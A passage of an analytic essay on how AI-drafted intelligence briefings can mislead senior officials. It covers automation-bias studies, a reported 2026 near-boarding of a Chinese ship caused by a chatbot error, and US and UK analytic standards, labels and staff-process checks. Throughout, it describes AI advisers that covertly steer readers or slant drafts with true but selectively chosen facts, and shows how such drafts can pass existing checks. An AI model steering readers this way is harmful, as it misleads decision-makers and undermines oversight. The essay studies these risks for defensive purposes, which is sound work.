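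The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. They were also better at the task, so they needed advice less, but the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The researchers suggest that military education helps people use AI properly, but acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. Cadets differ from other students in many ways besides their courses. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

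Something other than knowledge of AI may have protected the cadets, since an index of their knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Requarth cites a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

In an earlier study, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI leaned slightly toward distrust, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Very few people were in the best-informed group, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. Senior officials who have had a short course and a few months with a chatbot might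 be among those who rely on AI too much, although nobody in the study was selected for holding high office.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but in this experiment the recommendation was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label gave the cadets no useful information. People trained to look for signs of reliability can be misled by false ones, and an AI draft in an agency's standard format has several of them.

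It is harder to say whether the cadets rejected too much good advice. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public did so in 45.1 percent, but it counts anyone who kept their original answer as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets each completed five rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. That is close to the 516 trials the paper counts, so the count probably includes cadets who had the right answer from the start and agreed with the AI.

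A campaign to make officials suspicious of every AI draft would also have drawbacks, because rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

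The analysts followed the agent 86 percent of the time, while the cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time. The most likely reason for the gap is that the cadets could check the advice. Their figure comes from the easier rounds, in which all the distinguishing features were at least partly visible and the cadets could compare the picture with the guide. The analysts faced questions with no correct answer to look up. A senior official reading a one-page brief on another government's intentions is in a position closer to the analysts', and usually has even less of the underlying evidence than they did.

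### Learning whom to trust

Officials who use AI drafts every day might learn from experience how far to trust them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people learn this. Participants, who were psychology students in the first experiment, answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

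People who learned the correct answer after each conversation ended up following the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong assistant 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent, though the paper treats the two as equally persuasive. Participants tended to start with high trust and lower it only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

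Senior officials get little feedback of this kind because, as in the strike example, they often can't learn whether a warning was right. Many other intelligence judgments take years to resolve, and by then the office may have replaced the model that drafted the page. Officials may therefore use AI drafts for years without learning when to distrust them.

Readers' satisfaction is also poor evidence that a draft is good. In a September 2026 experiment, AI advisers covertly steered participants toward worse options, yet participants mostly still called the advisers helpful, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

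More accurate models could make deference worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more of a system's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes a serious error in 10 briefs out of 100 and the staff catch 8 of them, so 2 reach the minister. With a better model that makes only 3 such errors, 2 would still reach the minister if the staff had grown used to good drafts and caught only 1.

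### Retired officials as judges

In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo asked two panels of retired senior public servants to score briefing notes. These panels are about as close as published experiments come to senior readers. A machine wrote some of the notes, people wrote others, and people edited a machine's draft for the rest. Only one panel knew that a machine had been involved.

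The panels found that the machine-written notes were not useful by themselves, though they might help a human analyst. It is reassuring that these experienced readers did not accept weak work just because it looked like a briefing note. But the tools were much older than today's models, and the panels probably rejected the notes partly because they were badly written. Current models write well enough that readers can no longer tell from the style that the content is weak. The retired officials were also grading the notes against a scoring guide, which makes people read more critically than they would between meetings. They had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether a note would have changed one.

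None of these experiments tested serving senior officials, and the cadets were 22 years old on average. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as providing the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they recommend testing mid- and late-career officers. Greater knowledge might make such officers defer less, but years of relying on other people's summaries might make them defer more.

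### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, the U.S. military nearly boarded a Chinese ship, which shows what can happen when an analyst defers to AI and everyone above trusts the analyst. Lillis and Cohen first reported the incident for CNN, citing four anonymous sources. The fullest retelling is The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

A military intelligence analyst asked an AI chatbot about data related to a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to format the conclusion as a regular intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined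 the report more closely, found that its contents came from a chatbot, and called off the operation.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, and that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions. The sources also said similar errors had happened before. No public count of these errors exists, and a count would leave out any that nobody caught.

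This incident shows how a chatbot's false claim gained authority from its format. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had trained or instructed the chatbot to alarm its readers, so the incident is not evidence of tuning for impact. A chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen is something to check, but the same sentence in a standard report appears to have an agency's work behind it.

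"Automation bias" describes the analyst's mistake better than the commanders'. The commanders seem to have trusted an intelligence report, as they had every day of the war, without knowing that an AI had supplied its main finding. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped, because they had no reason to think an AI was involved. The cadets in the aircraft test, by contrast, knew whether their adviser was a person or a machine.

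People made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993, US intelligence concluded that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, but inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found no such cargo. Fewer people had to be wrong in the 2026 case, where, according to published accounts, errors by one analyst and one chatbot were enough to launch aircraft.

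The officials whose closer reading stopped the boarding did well, although they did it very late. It is unclear from the accounts what prompted them. The system has a working final check if such readings are routine, but the outcome depended on luck if someone just happened to have a doubt.

### Time pressure and agreement in meetings

In a crisis, officials also have to decide quickly and as a group. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh argued that AI could speed up these decisions by collecting information faster, or slow them down by giving leaders more material to weigh. It could also suggest an idea that nobody in the meeting had thought of, or deepen groupthink if leaders overestimated its knowledge. The essay did not test these predictions, and the evidence supports some better than others.

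Haste presumably makes deference more likely, since checking takes time. But the analysts in the Anthropic trial had about an hour and still followed the agent on most decisions, so removing time pressure would not remove deference. Speed may do more harm by reducing the number of people who read a document. Kahn and colleagues describe how twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting tool called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those two thousand did work that software does better, but some of them could also have said that a target looked wrong.

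Group pressure can silence people who have doubts. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, students judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The students agreed with the actors in about a third of these trials, although the right answer was obvious. When one actor gave the right answer, the students agreed with the majority about a quarter as often.

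Senior advisers feel this pressure as well. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger told President Kennedy in writing that he opposed the plan, but he said little against it in the decisive meetings and later reproached himself for his silence. The psychologist Irving Janis made the episode a leading example of groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts because they want to agree.

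An AI draft can lead advisers to agree before they meet, without their pressuring one another. Suppose five advisers are each evenly torn between a blockade and an air strike. If they decide separately, all five will favour the blockade in about 3 percent of meetings (0.5⁵). If instead they have all worked with a model that leans toward the blockade, and each follows it 86 percent of the time, as the analysts followed their agent, all five will favour the blockade in 47 percent of meetings (0.86⁵).

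The 47 percent figure is probably too high, because real advisers rarely start out undecided, and a defence secretary who has argued for air power for thirty years will not drop it because of a draft. But even a smaller effect would make the advisers' agreement weaker evidence than it seems to the president, and an adviser with private doubts would more often face four confident colleagues instead of a divided group.

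## Checks on the document

Experienced readers often fail to notice that a draft is steering them, so governments also put safeguards in the document, such as source notes, standard terms for probability and labels on text that AI helped write. Many of the current rules date from the reforms that followed the Iraq briefs. They work best against false or poorly supported claims. They are less effective when a draft misleads with true sentences, because the reader sees only the facts that the drafter chose.

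### The US analytic standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for all American intelligence agencies' analytic papers in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive contains nine "tradecraft standards", six of which directly concern slant. Each agency must run a programme that evaluates its papers against all nine.

| Standard | What analysts must do | What a true but slanted draft can still do |
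|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources | Describe the chosen sources well and ignore the rest |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood, the confidence behind it and the reasons for doubt | Put the doubts where few people will read them |
| Facts and judgments | Separate reported information from assumptions and judgments | Report only the information that favours one judgment |
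| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Include a feeble alternative and dismiss it |
| Argument | Put the main message first and acknowledge significant contrary information | Treat the contrary information as insignificant |
| Change | Explain changes from earlier judgments and report significant disagreements between agencies | Treat a disagreement as minor |

The duty to acknowledge contrary information comes closest to a ban on slanted selection of evidence. In the border example, it would require the drafter to mention that the same brigades trained in the area last spring and went home. But an official can't enforce this duty just by reading the brief, because a brief that omits contrary evidence looks the same as one on a case where there is none.

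Analysts who think a paper is biased can complain to their own agency and then to the ombudsman at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. This check works only if the analyst knows what the paper left out. If a model drafted the paper from forty cables and the analyst read only the draft, there may be nobody who knows enough to complain.

Under one part of the accuracy standard, the message a reader receives should be the one the analyst intended to send. A persuasive page that alarmed a minister exactly as much as its drafter wanted would meet this requirement, although it would break the separate rule against shaping analysis for a policy.

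Graders may also disagree. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind Directive 203, one of which is that people can apply its standards consistently. Two careful graders could easily reach different conclusions about whether contrary information is "significant".

Britain's equivalent comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post the government created after the Butler review. Its Common Analytical Standards (PHIA, 2025) likewise require analysts to include contradictory information that significantly affects a judgement. Analysts must also keep a fully referenced version of each paper for audit and record in it how they tested rival hypotheses, so an auditor may see much more than the minister does.

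### Source notes

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how American analytic papers cite their evidence. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, and should cite the most original version of the information. They should describe anything that affects a source's reliability, such as its age, access or motives. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of all the sources, including which matter most and which truly corroborate each other.

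These endnotes are a good defence against false corroboration. If five briefs repeat one informant's story, a reader can trace their endnotes back to the same report, unless someone along the way has concealed where the story came from.

Endnotes are a poor defence against omission. An endnote shows what the drafter used, and ODNI forbids analysts to list further references solely to show how widely they searched. The rule stops analysts from padding papers with impressive lists, but if a model reads forty cables and uses six, the reader sees six notes and has no way to ask about the other thirty-four.

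Source notes can also arrive too late. In a crisis, an agency may send out a paper without full sourcing and reissue it with the notes within 30 days. The crisis may be over by then, as the Cuban missile crisis was after 13 days.

The directive binds only intelligence agencies and covers only the types of paper that they and ODNI have listed. The White House memorandum that may have been Nixon's only morning reading came from National Security Council staff, so the directive would not cover a modern version of it or most options papers. A newer standard for agencies, which ODNI signed in December 2024, covers citations of public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network.

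### Words and numbers for probability

In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office responsible, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

To prevent this, ODNI now ties likelihood terms to ranges, and PHIA tells British analysts to use a similar scale called the Probability Yardstick.

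| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

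A reviewer can use the scales to catch phrases such as "may well" and "cannot be ruled out", which sound alarming without committing the drafter to any probability. But each term on the scales covers a wide range. An American analyst can accurately call a war "unlikely" when its probability is 44 percent, and "likely" when it is 56. An official who would act at 70 percent can't tell from the word "likely" whether the estimate is above or below that level.

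The drafter can also choose which outcome to describe. If the chance of an attack is 30 percent, "an attack is unlikely" and "the army will probably stay where it is" both comply with the scale. A third version, "there is a 30 percent chance of war", may worry the reader more than either.

ODNI also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Confidence describes how good the evidence is, and likelihood describes how probable the event is. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember the "high" and attach it to the attack. Some past estimates used confidence terms without explaining them, including the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, according to NIU, the US intelligence agencies' university. Separating the two statements removes the confusion, but it lets a drafter open with "an attack is likely" and leave "our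 confidence is low" for the last paragraph.

Stating probabilities as numbers would give the drafter less room to persuade. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments in which national security professionals considered hypothetical decisions about risky actions, with the chances expressed in either words or numbers. Participants who read numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more open to gathering further information. Critics of numbers had long predicted the opposite, arguing that numbers would make estimates look more scientific than they are and so encourage rash decisions.

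When participants made the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose judgment was worst to begin with. So although numbers seem to make readers more cautious, they seem to have the opposite effect on some writers.

A model tuned for impact could exaggerate with "80 percent" as easily as with "very likely". But an office can check numbers for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives 80 percent in a hundred briefs and the event follows in 55 of them, the office can measure the slant. This check works for frequent forecasts, such as whether a ceasefire will last the week. For rare decisions about war, it would take decades to collect enough cases.

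### The Turing Institute's recommendations

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should tell senior officials about AI's part in an assessment. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials used invented output from an AI classification system to respond to a threat to an election.

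The officials questioned the AI's findings much harder than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted it more to detect an event than to explain what caused it, and would not take high-stakes action on its findings without other evidence. Those who understood the technology dominated the discussion. One of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

This looks like the opposite of deference, but the officials knew that the findings came from an AI and that researchers were watching them. The commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship knew neither of those things about their report. The exercise also used a classifier's verdicts, which are easier to distrust than well-written prose.

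Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- PHIA should set standard terms for AI's limitations, and a threshold for telling decision makers that analysts have used it.
- Assessments should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- The UK's training academy for intelligence assessment should find out what AI training analysts need.
- Decision makers and their staff should receive basic briefings on AI.
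- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI-derived intelligence.
- The government should create a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems used in intelligence.

Most of this deals with whether a system is accurate and would do little about slant. In the proposed method, analysts combine a model's accuracy and past consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating, which then influences the probability term they choose. A drafting model that never misstated a cable but always chose the alarming ones could earn an excellent rating. Accreditation comes closest to addressing slant, because it would record each system's known biases.

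The researchers recognised that AI could narrow what analysts see. They compared an AI that sorts intelligence to someone who repeatedly searches the same haystack while ignoring the rest of the field. But providing technical detail on request helps only an official who already suspects a problem.

Interviewees generally thought a final paper would rarely need more than a statement that AI had played a part, and that minor uses could go unmentioned. One reason was that detail about a tool might lead readers to give its output more weight than other evidence. PHIA's standards, published eleven months later, do not mention AI. Under the standards, analysts must record the methods they use and "may" refer to them in the paper.

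### The US rule on AI-written intelligence

American agencies have had stricter rules. Under President Biden, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) prohibited agencies from issuing reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs without sufficient warnings". The warnings had to let readers recognise where the report came from. The framework also classed the use of AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence as "high-impact", which required testing, training and human oversight.

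That ban has probably lapsed. It carried out a presidential memorandum, NSM-25, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded on 5 June 2026 along with "associated guidance". ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported the change in the same terms. The new memorandum doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" very likely refers to it, since NSM-25 ordered it.

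A broader rule, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, may survive. It took effect three days before Biden left office and requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. It has exceptions for operations, security and the protection of sources, and it doesn't cover free public chatbots that an agency uses without modification.

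Directive 505 rests partly on laws that the new memorandum did not touch, and ODNI amended it after Donald Trump took office but kept the disclosure rule. But the directive was also written to advance NSM-25, so a lawyer could argue that it, too, no longer applies because it is associated guidance. The Federation of American Scientists' online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows it as current, but this is weak evidence because the list is undated and its latest entry is from March 2025.

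The White House ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, and a classified annex, within 90 days (by 3 September 2026). The memorandum itself doesn't require agencies to tell readers that AI wrote a report. It does require them to ensure that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that their missions depend on. If agencies treat a change in persuasiveness as material, this provision would cover the kind of routine update that made GPT-4o more persuasive.

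The 2024 ban was narrow even while it was in force, because a draft was arguably no longer based "solely" on AI once an analyst had rewritten a paragraph. The report on the Chinese ship dates from the spring of 2026, before the new memorandum. Its main finding came from a chatbot and AI formatted the report, so Directive 505 would probably have required a notice. Either the report had no notice or the commanders overlooked it.

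### Labels and warnings

A label works only if it changes how people read. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this effect in a 2025 study whose title gives the result, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as paying college athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model wrote the message, some read that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

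The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. The readers were ordinary citizens, but they read short written texts, a format close to a briefing.

A warning about persuasion works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) is the most direct test of the idea as of September 2026. It reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, in which each participant talked with a model instructed to change their view. Beforehand, some read a general warning that models can make honest mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they "may present information in a biased or selective way". In the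 second experiment, others also read a specific warning that revealed which side the model would take.

| Experiment | Warning | Effect on attitude change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, GPT-4.1 | General | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| Fifteen political issues, Grok 4.5 | General | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| Fifteen political issues, Grok 4.5 | General and specific | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

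Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60, when the results are pooled as percentages. When they are pooled in points, the reduction is 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point change among people who saw no warning. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the size of the change varied a lot between topics, so "roughly half" may overstate the reduction. But some of the 8.4 points probably wasn't persuasion. The model was mostly used to argue against people with strong views, and extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle when people answer twice. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than these figures suggest.

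Revealing which way the model leaned had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit, but an office that can't tell which way its drafting model leans may not lose much by using a general notice.

Trust in AI overall did not fall significantly, which is reassuring for offices that want staff to keep using good tools. But every model in these experiments was used to persuade, and nobody has shown that warned readers still give appropriate weight to an honest draft. A minister who sees the same notice every morning may also stop reading it.

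Deciding which drafts need a notice is also difficult. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes that disclosure in policymaking should increase as AI moves from improving the language to contributing substance. That is sensible for assigning credit for ideas, but it could miss slant, because Giannouris and colleagues found that models given a goal kept nearly all the facts and changed their order and wording. An officer who asks a model only to "tighten" a page would have little to disclose under this principle, and could still send up a slanted page.

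### A marked-up briefing

Suppose that Ardia, a fictional state, may be about to seize Tessen, an island belonging to an ally. An official must decide whether to send a naval escort, and will do so if the chance of a landing is at least 50 percent. A model has read the whole file and written six sentences, all of them true:

1. There is a serious possibility that Ardia will land troops on Tessen within two weeks.
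2. Fourteen landing ships are in port at Kesh, almost three times the usual number.
3. Two reports indicate that the fleet's commander expects orders to sail within days.
4. We have high confidence that a landing would very likely succeed.
5. On Monday, Ardia's foreign minister refused to rule out the use of force.
6. After Friday, the escort can no longer reach Tessen within a week.

| Sentence | What the checks catch | What the file also contains, and the page does not |
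|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Serious possibility" is not on the scale. The office's estimate is 58 percent, so the term should be "likely". | The navy's analysts put the chance at 25 percent. |
| 2 | Nothing. The source note leads to a satellite image that shows fourteen ships. | Thirteen ships were there in the same week last year for an exercise, and then left. |
| 3 | Both source notes lead to one informant, whose story an allied service had passed on. | The same informant has given three false alarms. |
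| 4 | It combines a confidence level with a likelihood. | Ardia has not called up its reservists, as it did before its last two landings. |
| 5 | Nothing. The quotation is accurate. | On Tuesday, the same minister offered talks. |
| 6 | Nothing. The sailing time is correct. | Patrol aircraft could reach Tessen in three hours. |

The checks find three faults in the text, and source notes written to ODNI's standard would probably also reveal the informant's poor record. The corrected brief calls a landing "likely", attributes the commander's expectation to one informant with a poor record, and states its confidence separately. It may also carry a label and a general warning. It looks more trustworthy than before but still omits five relevant facts.

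Directive 203 obliges an analyst to include four of the five omitted items if they are significant: the navy's dissent, last year's exercise, the absence of a call-up and the offer of talks. But a reader can't tell from the briefing alone that they are missing. If the office published a paper on last year's exercise, the duty to explain changes in judgment might require the analyst to mention it. The directive doesn't require any mention of the aircraft, because it tells analysts to consider other explanations of events, not other courses of action.

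The missing dissent could change the decision. An official who gave the office's and the navy's estimates equal weight would put the chance of a landing at (58 + 25) / 2, or about 42 percent, and keep the escort in port. An official who had only the corrected page might take "likely" to mean the middle of its range, about 68 percent, and send the escort.

The warning might help here. If the official began at 30 percent and the warning halved the page's effect, the estimate would rise only to about 49 percent, and the escort would stay in port. But suppose that in another crisis the navy agrees with the office, there was no exercise last year, and the whole file supports an estimate of 68 percent. The official would read the same page with the same warning, stop at about 49 percent again, and leave the island without an escort.

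## Checks in the staff process

In the Tessen example, the official needed the navy's estimate and last year's ship count, and could not have found either by checking the text of the briefing. A colleague who had read the file and opposed sending the escort would probably have mentioned both. Governments can therefore also guard against slant by choosing who drafts a paper, who can object to it and who tests the tools that write it.

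### Multiple advocacy

The best-known plan of this kind is multiple advocacy. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that presidents turn disagreements between departments into an organised debate. The president would have to make sure that someone argues for each serious option, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect the decision.

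*The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Renshon and Renshon, 2008) lists the conditions under which multiple advocacy works. The advocates must hold different views and have no major gaps between them in influence, competence, information, analytic support or bargaining skill. The president must take part, and there must be enough time for a real argument. A "custodian", usually a senior adviser, watches for imbalances between the advocates, while the president acts as "magistrate" and decides.

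George and Eric Stern reviewed the idea 30 years later in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that such practices had helped governments find avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for a clear evaluation. Destler had objected in *Comment* (1972) that George defined the custodian's role carefully but didn't explain how the custodian would get the leverage to perform it.

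The Carter administration came close to George's design in its first two years. *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, a 1988 thesis by Moens, studied four of the administration's decisions, including its response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. Moens found that the system did not produce a range of options when the advisers already agreed. In that situation, the custodian could improve the debate by joining it, which George had advised against.

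AI drafting could make one of George's conditions easier to meet and another harder. A small agency with a good model could write papers as polished as the Pentagon's, which would reduce the gap in analytic support. But Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect the richest departments to build the best systems and gain influence from owning them. If every department uses the same model, the advisers may arrive already in agreement, as Carter's sometimes did.

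### When rival drafters reveal more

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) identifies when competition between persuaders leaves a reader better informed. The result applies to the strike example, in which a lone drafter who always wanted a strike got 60 approved in 100 cases, half of them needless. Suppose a second drafter never wants a strike and can investigate the same facts. Whenever the official is about to strike without being certain of the threat, the second drafter gains by revealing everything, because the truth will prevent some of the strikes. The first drafter gains by doing the same whenever the official is holding back without being certain. Neither drafter is trying to inform the official, but the process continues until the official knows the truth and approves only the 30 strikes against real threats.

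Rivalry can also reduce what a reader learns. In the paper's example, each of two companies chooses whether to let customers find out if its drug works for them. Each drug works for 20 percent of customers. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work. The table shows each company's share of customers.

| | Company B reveals nothing | Company B reveals |
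|---|---|---|
| **Company A reveals nothing** | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| **Company A reveals** | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed their results. But A does better by staying silent whether B stays silent (25 percent instead of 20) or reveals its results (40 percent instead of 34). The same is true of B, so both stay silent and customers learn nothing. Two military services competing for a mission could behave the same way if only the navy knew whether a blockade would hold and only the air force knew whether a strike would destroy its target. If each company could also test the other's drug, each would want to expose its rival, and customers could learn everything.

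The general condition is that each rival, whatever the others reveal, can alone raise the total information to any higher level that all of them could reach together. If this holds, competition can't leave the reader less informed than coordination between the rivals would. If it doesn't, competition will leave the reader less informed under some preferences.

Offices that all work from one model's summary could satisfy this condition and still tell the official little, because they could reveal everything in the summary but not a cable that the model had left out. If the summary used six cables out of forty, the hawks and the doves would argue about those six. Rival drafters therefore need separate access to the whole file, and preferably at least one of them should read it without the shared model.

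The theory also assumes that nobody can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages. But readers have limited time, and AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders came largely from volume, so equal page limits would matter.

The rivals in the model reveal their information simultaneously. If they take turns, one may withhold a helpful fact for fear of prompting a damaging reply. But Wu and Ye tested a version with turns in a laboratory in *Competition in Persuasion*, and two competing senders still revealed more in total than one.

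Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe two news outlets that can publish at once or check the story first. Outlets rush if they care too little about informing the public, because a slow report exposes weak reporters. An embargo reduces the temptation to rush, and a custodian could have much the same effect by setting one deadline for every department's paper.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

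When advisers all agree, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against them. Robert Kennedy suggested this to his brother after the Bay of Pigs. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that groups performed better with either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, a debate between opposing plans, than with expert advice alone. However, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that devil's advocates mainly led people to bolster the view they already held, while sincere dissenters led groups to better solutions.

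The two findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere critic. An assigned critic is better than none but a poor replacement for someone who disagrees. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says it is hard to argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. She also notes that challenging a unanimous majority frees other people to speak, even when the challenger is wrong.

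Renshon and Renshon add that a sincere dissenter will look for allies and try to block the decision, while someone assigned to dissent probably won't. Leaders can neutralise both kinds. Lyndon Johnson reportedly sidelined George Ball, who opposed his Vietnam policy. Jimmy Carter held the final meeting on the disastrous 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran just after its only sceptic, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, had left town. A custodian could have moved the meeting so that Vance could attend.

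### Structured techniques

Agencies also try to make each analyst consider opposing views. A 2004 US law required structured analytic techniques, set procedures for weighing evidence. In one of the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the analyst makes a table with rival explanations as columns and items of evidence as rows. They rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 to 2, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

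Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, point out a flaw in how ACH scores hypotheses. Suppose five reports are used to judge whether an attack or an exercise is more likely. Four strongly fit an attack (2 each) and one strongly contradicts it (−2). For an exercise, three of the same reports are neutral (0), one fits weakly (1) and one contradicts weakly (−1). ACH adds up only the negative scores, so it ignores the four reports that support an attack and favours the exercise, which scores −1 to the attack's −2.

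A study tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. The analysts used 12 clues to estimate the chances that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes. Those with ACH training were better at judging which clues were useful, but those who used no set technique were slightly more accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) looked again at the same analysts and found that the ACH group made less use of how common each tribe was.

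In a later experiment, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts receive, and again found no advantage for ACH. They also describe a study in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so even more when the overlap was made obvious. Readers of the Iraq briefs could have made the same mistake when several briefs repeated one informant.

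Structured techniques may still help prevent omissions. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that US agencies had made little effort to measure whether the techniques worked. But in a small sample of intelligence papers, the minority that used them covered a broader range of outcomes. An analyst who has to fill in a column headed "exercise" is more likely to look up last year's ship count.

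Simple statistics worked much better than ACH in the British trial. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so it would help less if every analyst started from the same AI draft.

### Recording a judgment before reading

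No published trial has tested any of the AI-specific checks below on serving senior officials, so the evidence for them comes from related experiments.

Under the simplest proposal, officials write down their own estimate before they open the draft. Suppose the official in the Tessen case writes "30 percent", reads the page and then estimates 68 percent. A staff officer can then ask which sentence changed the estimate. If it was the one about the fourteen ships in port, the officer knows to check how many are usually there at that time of year.

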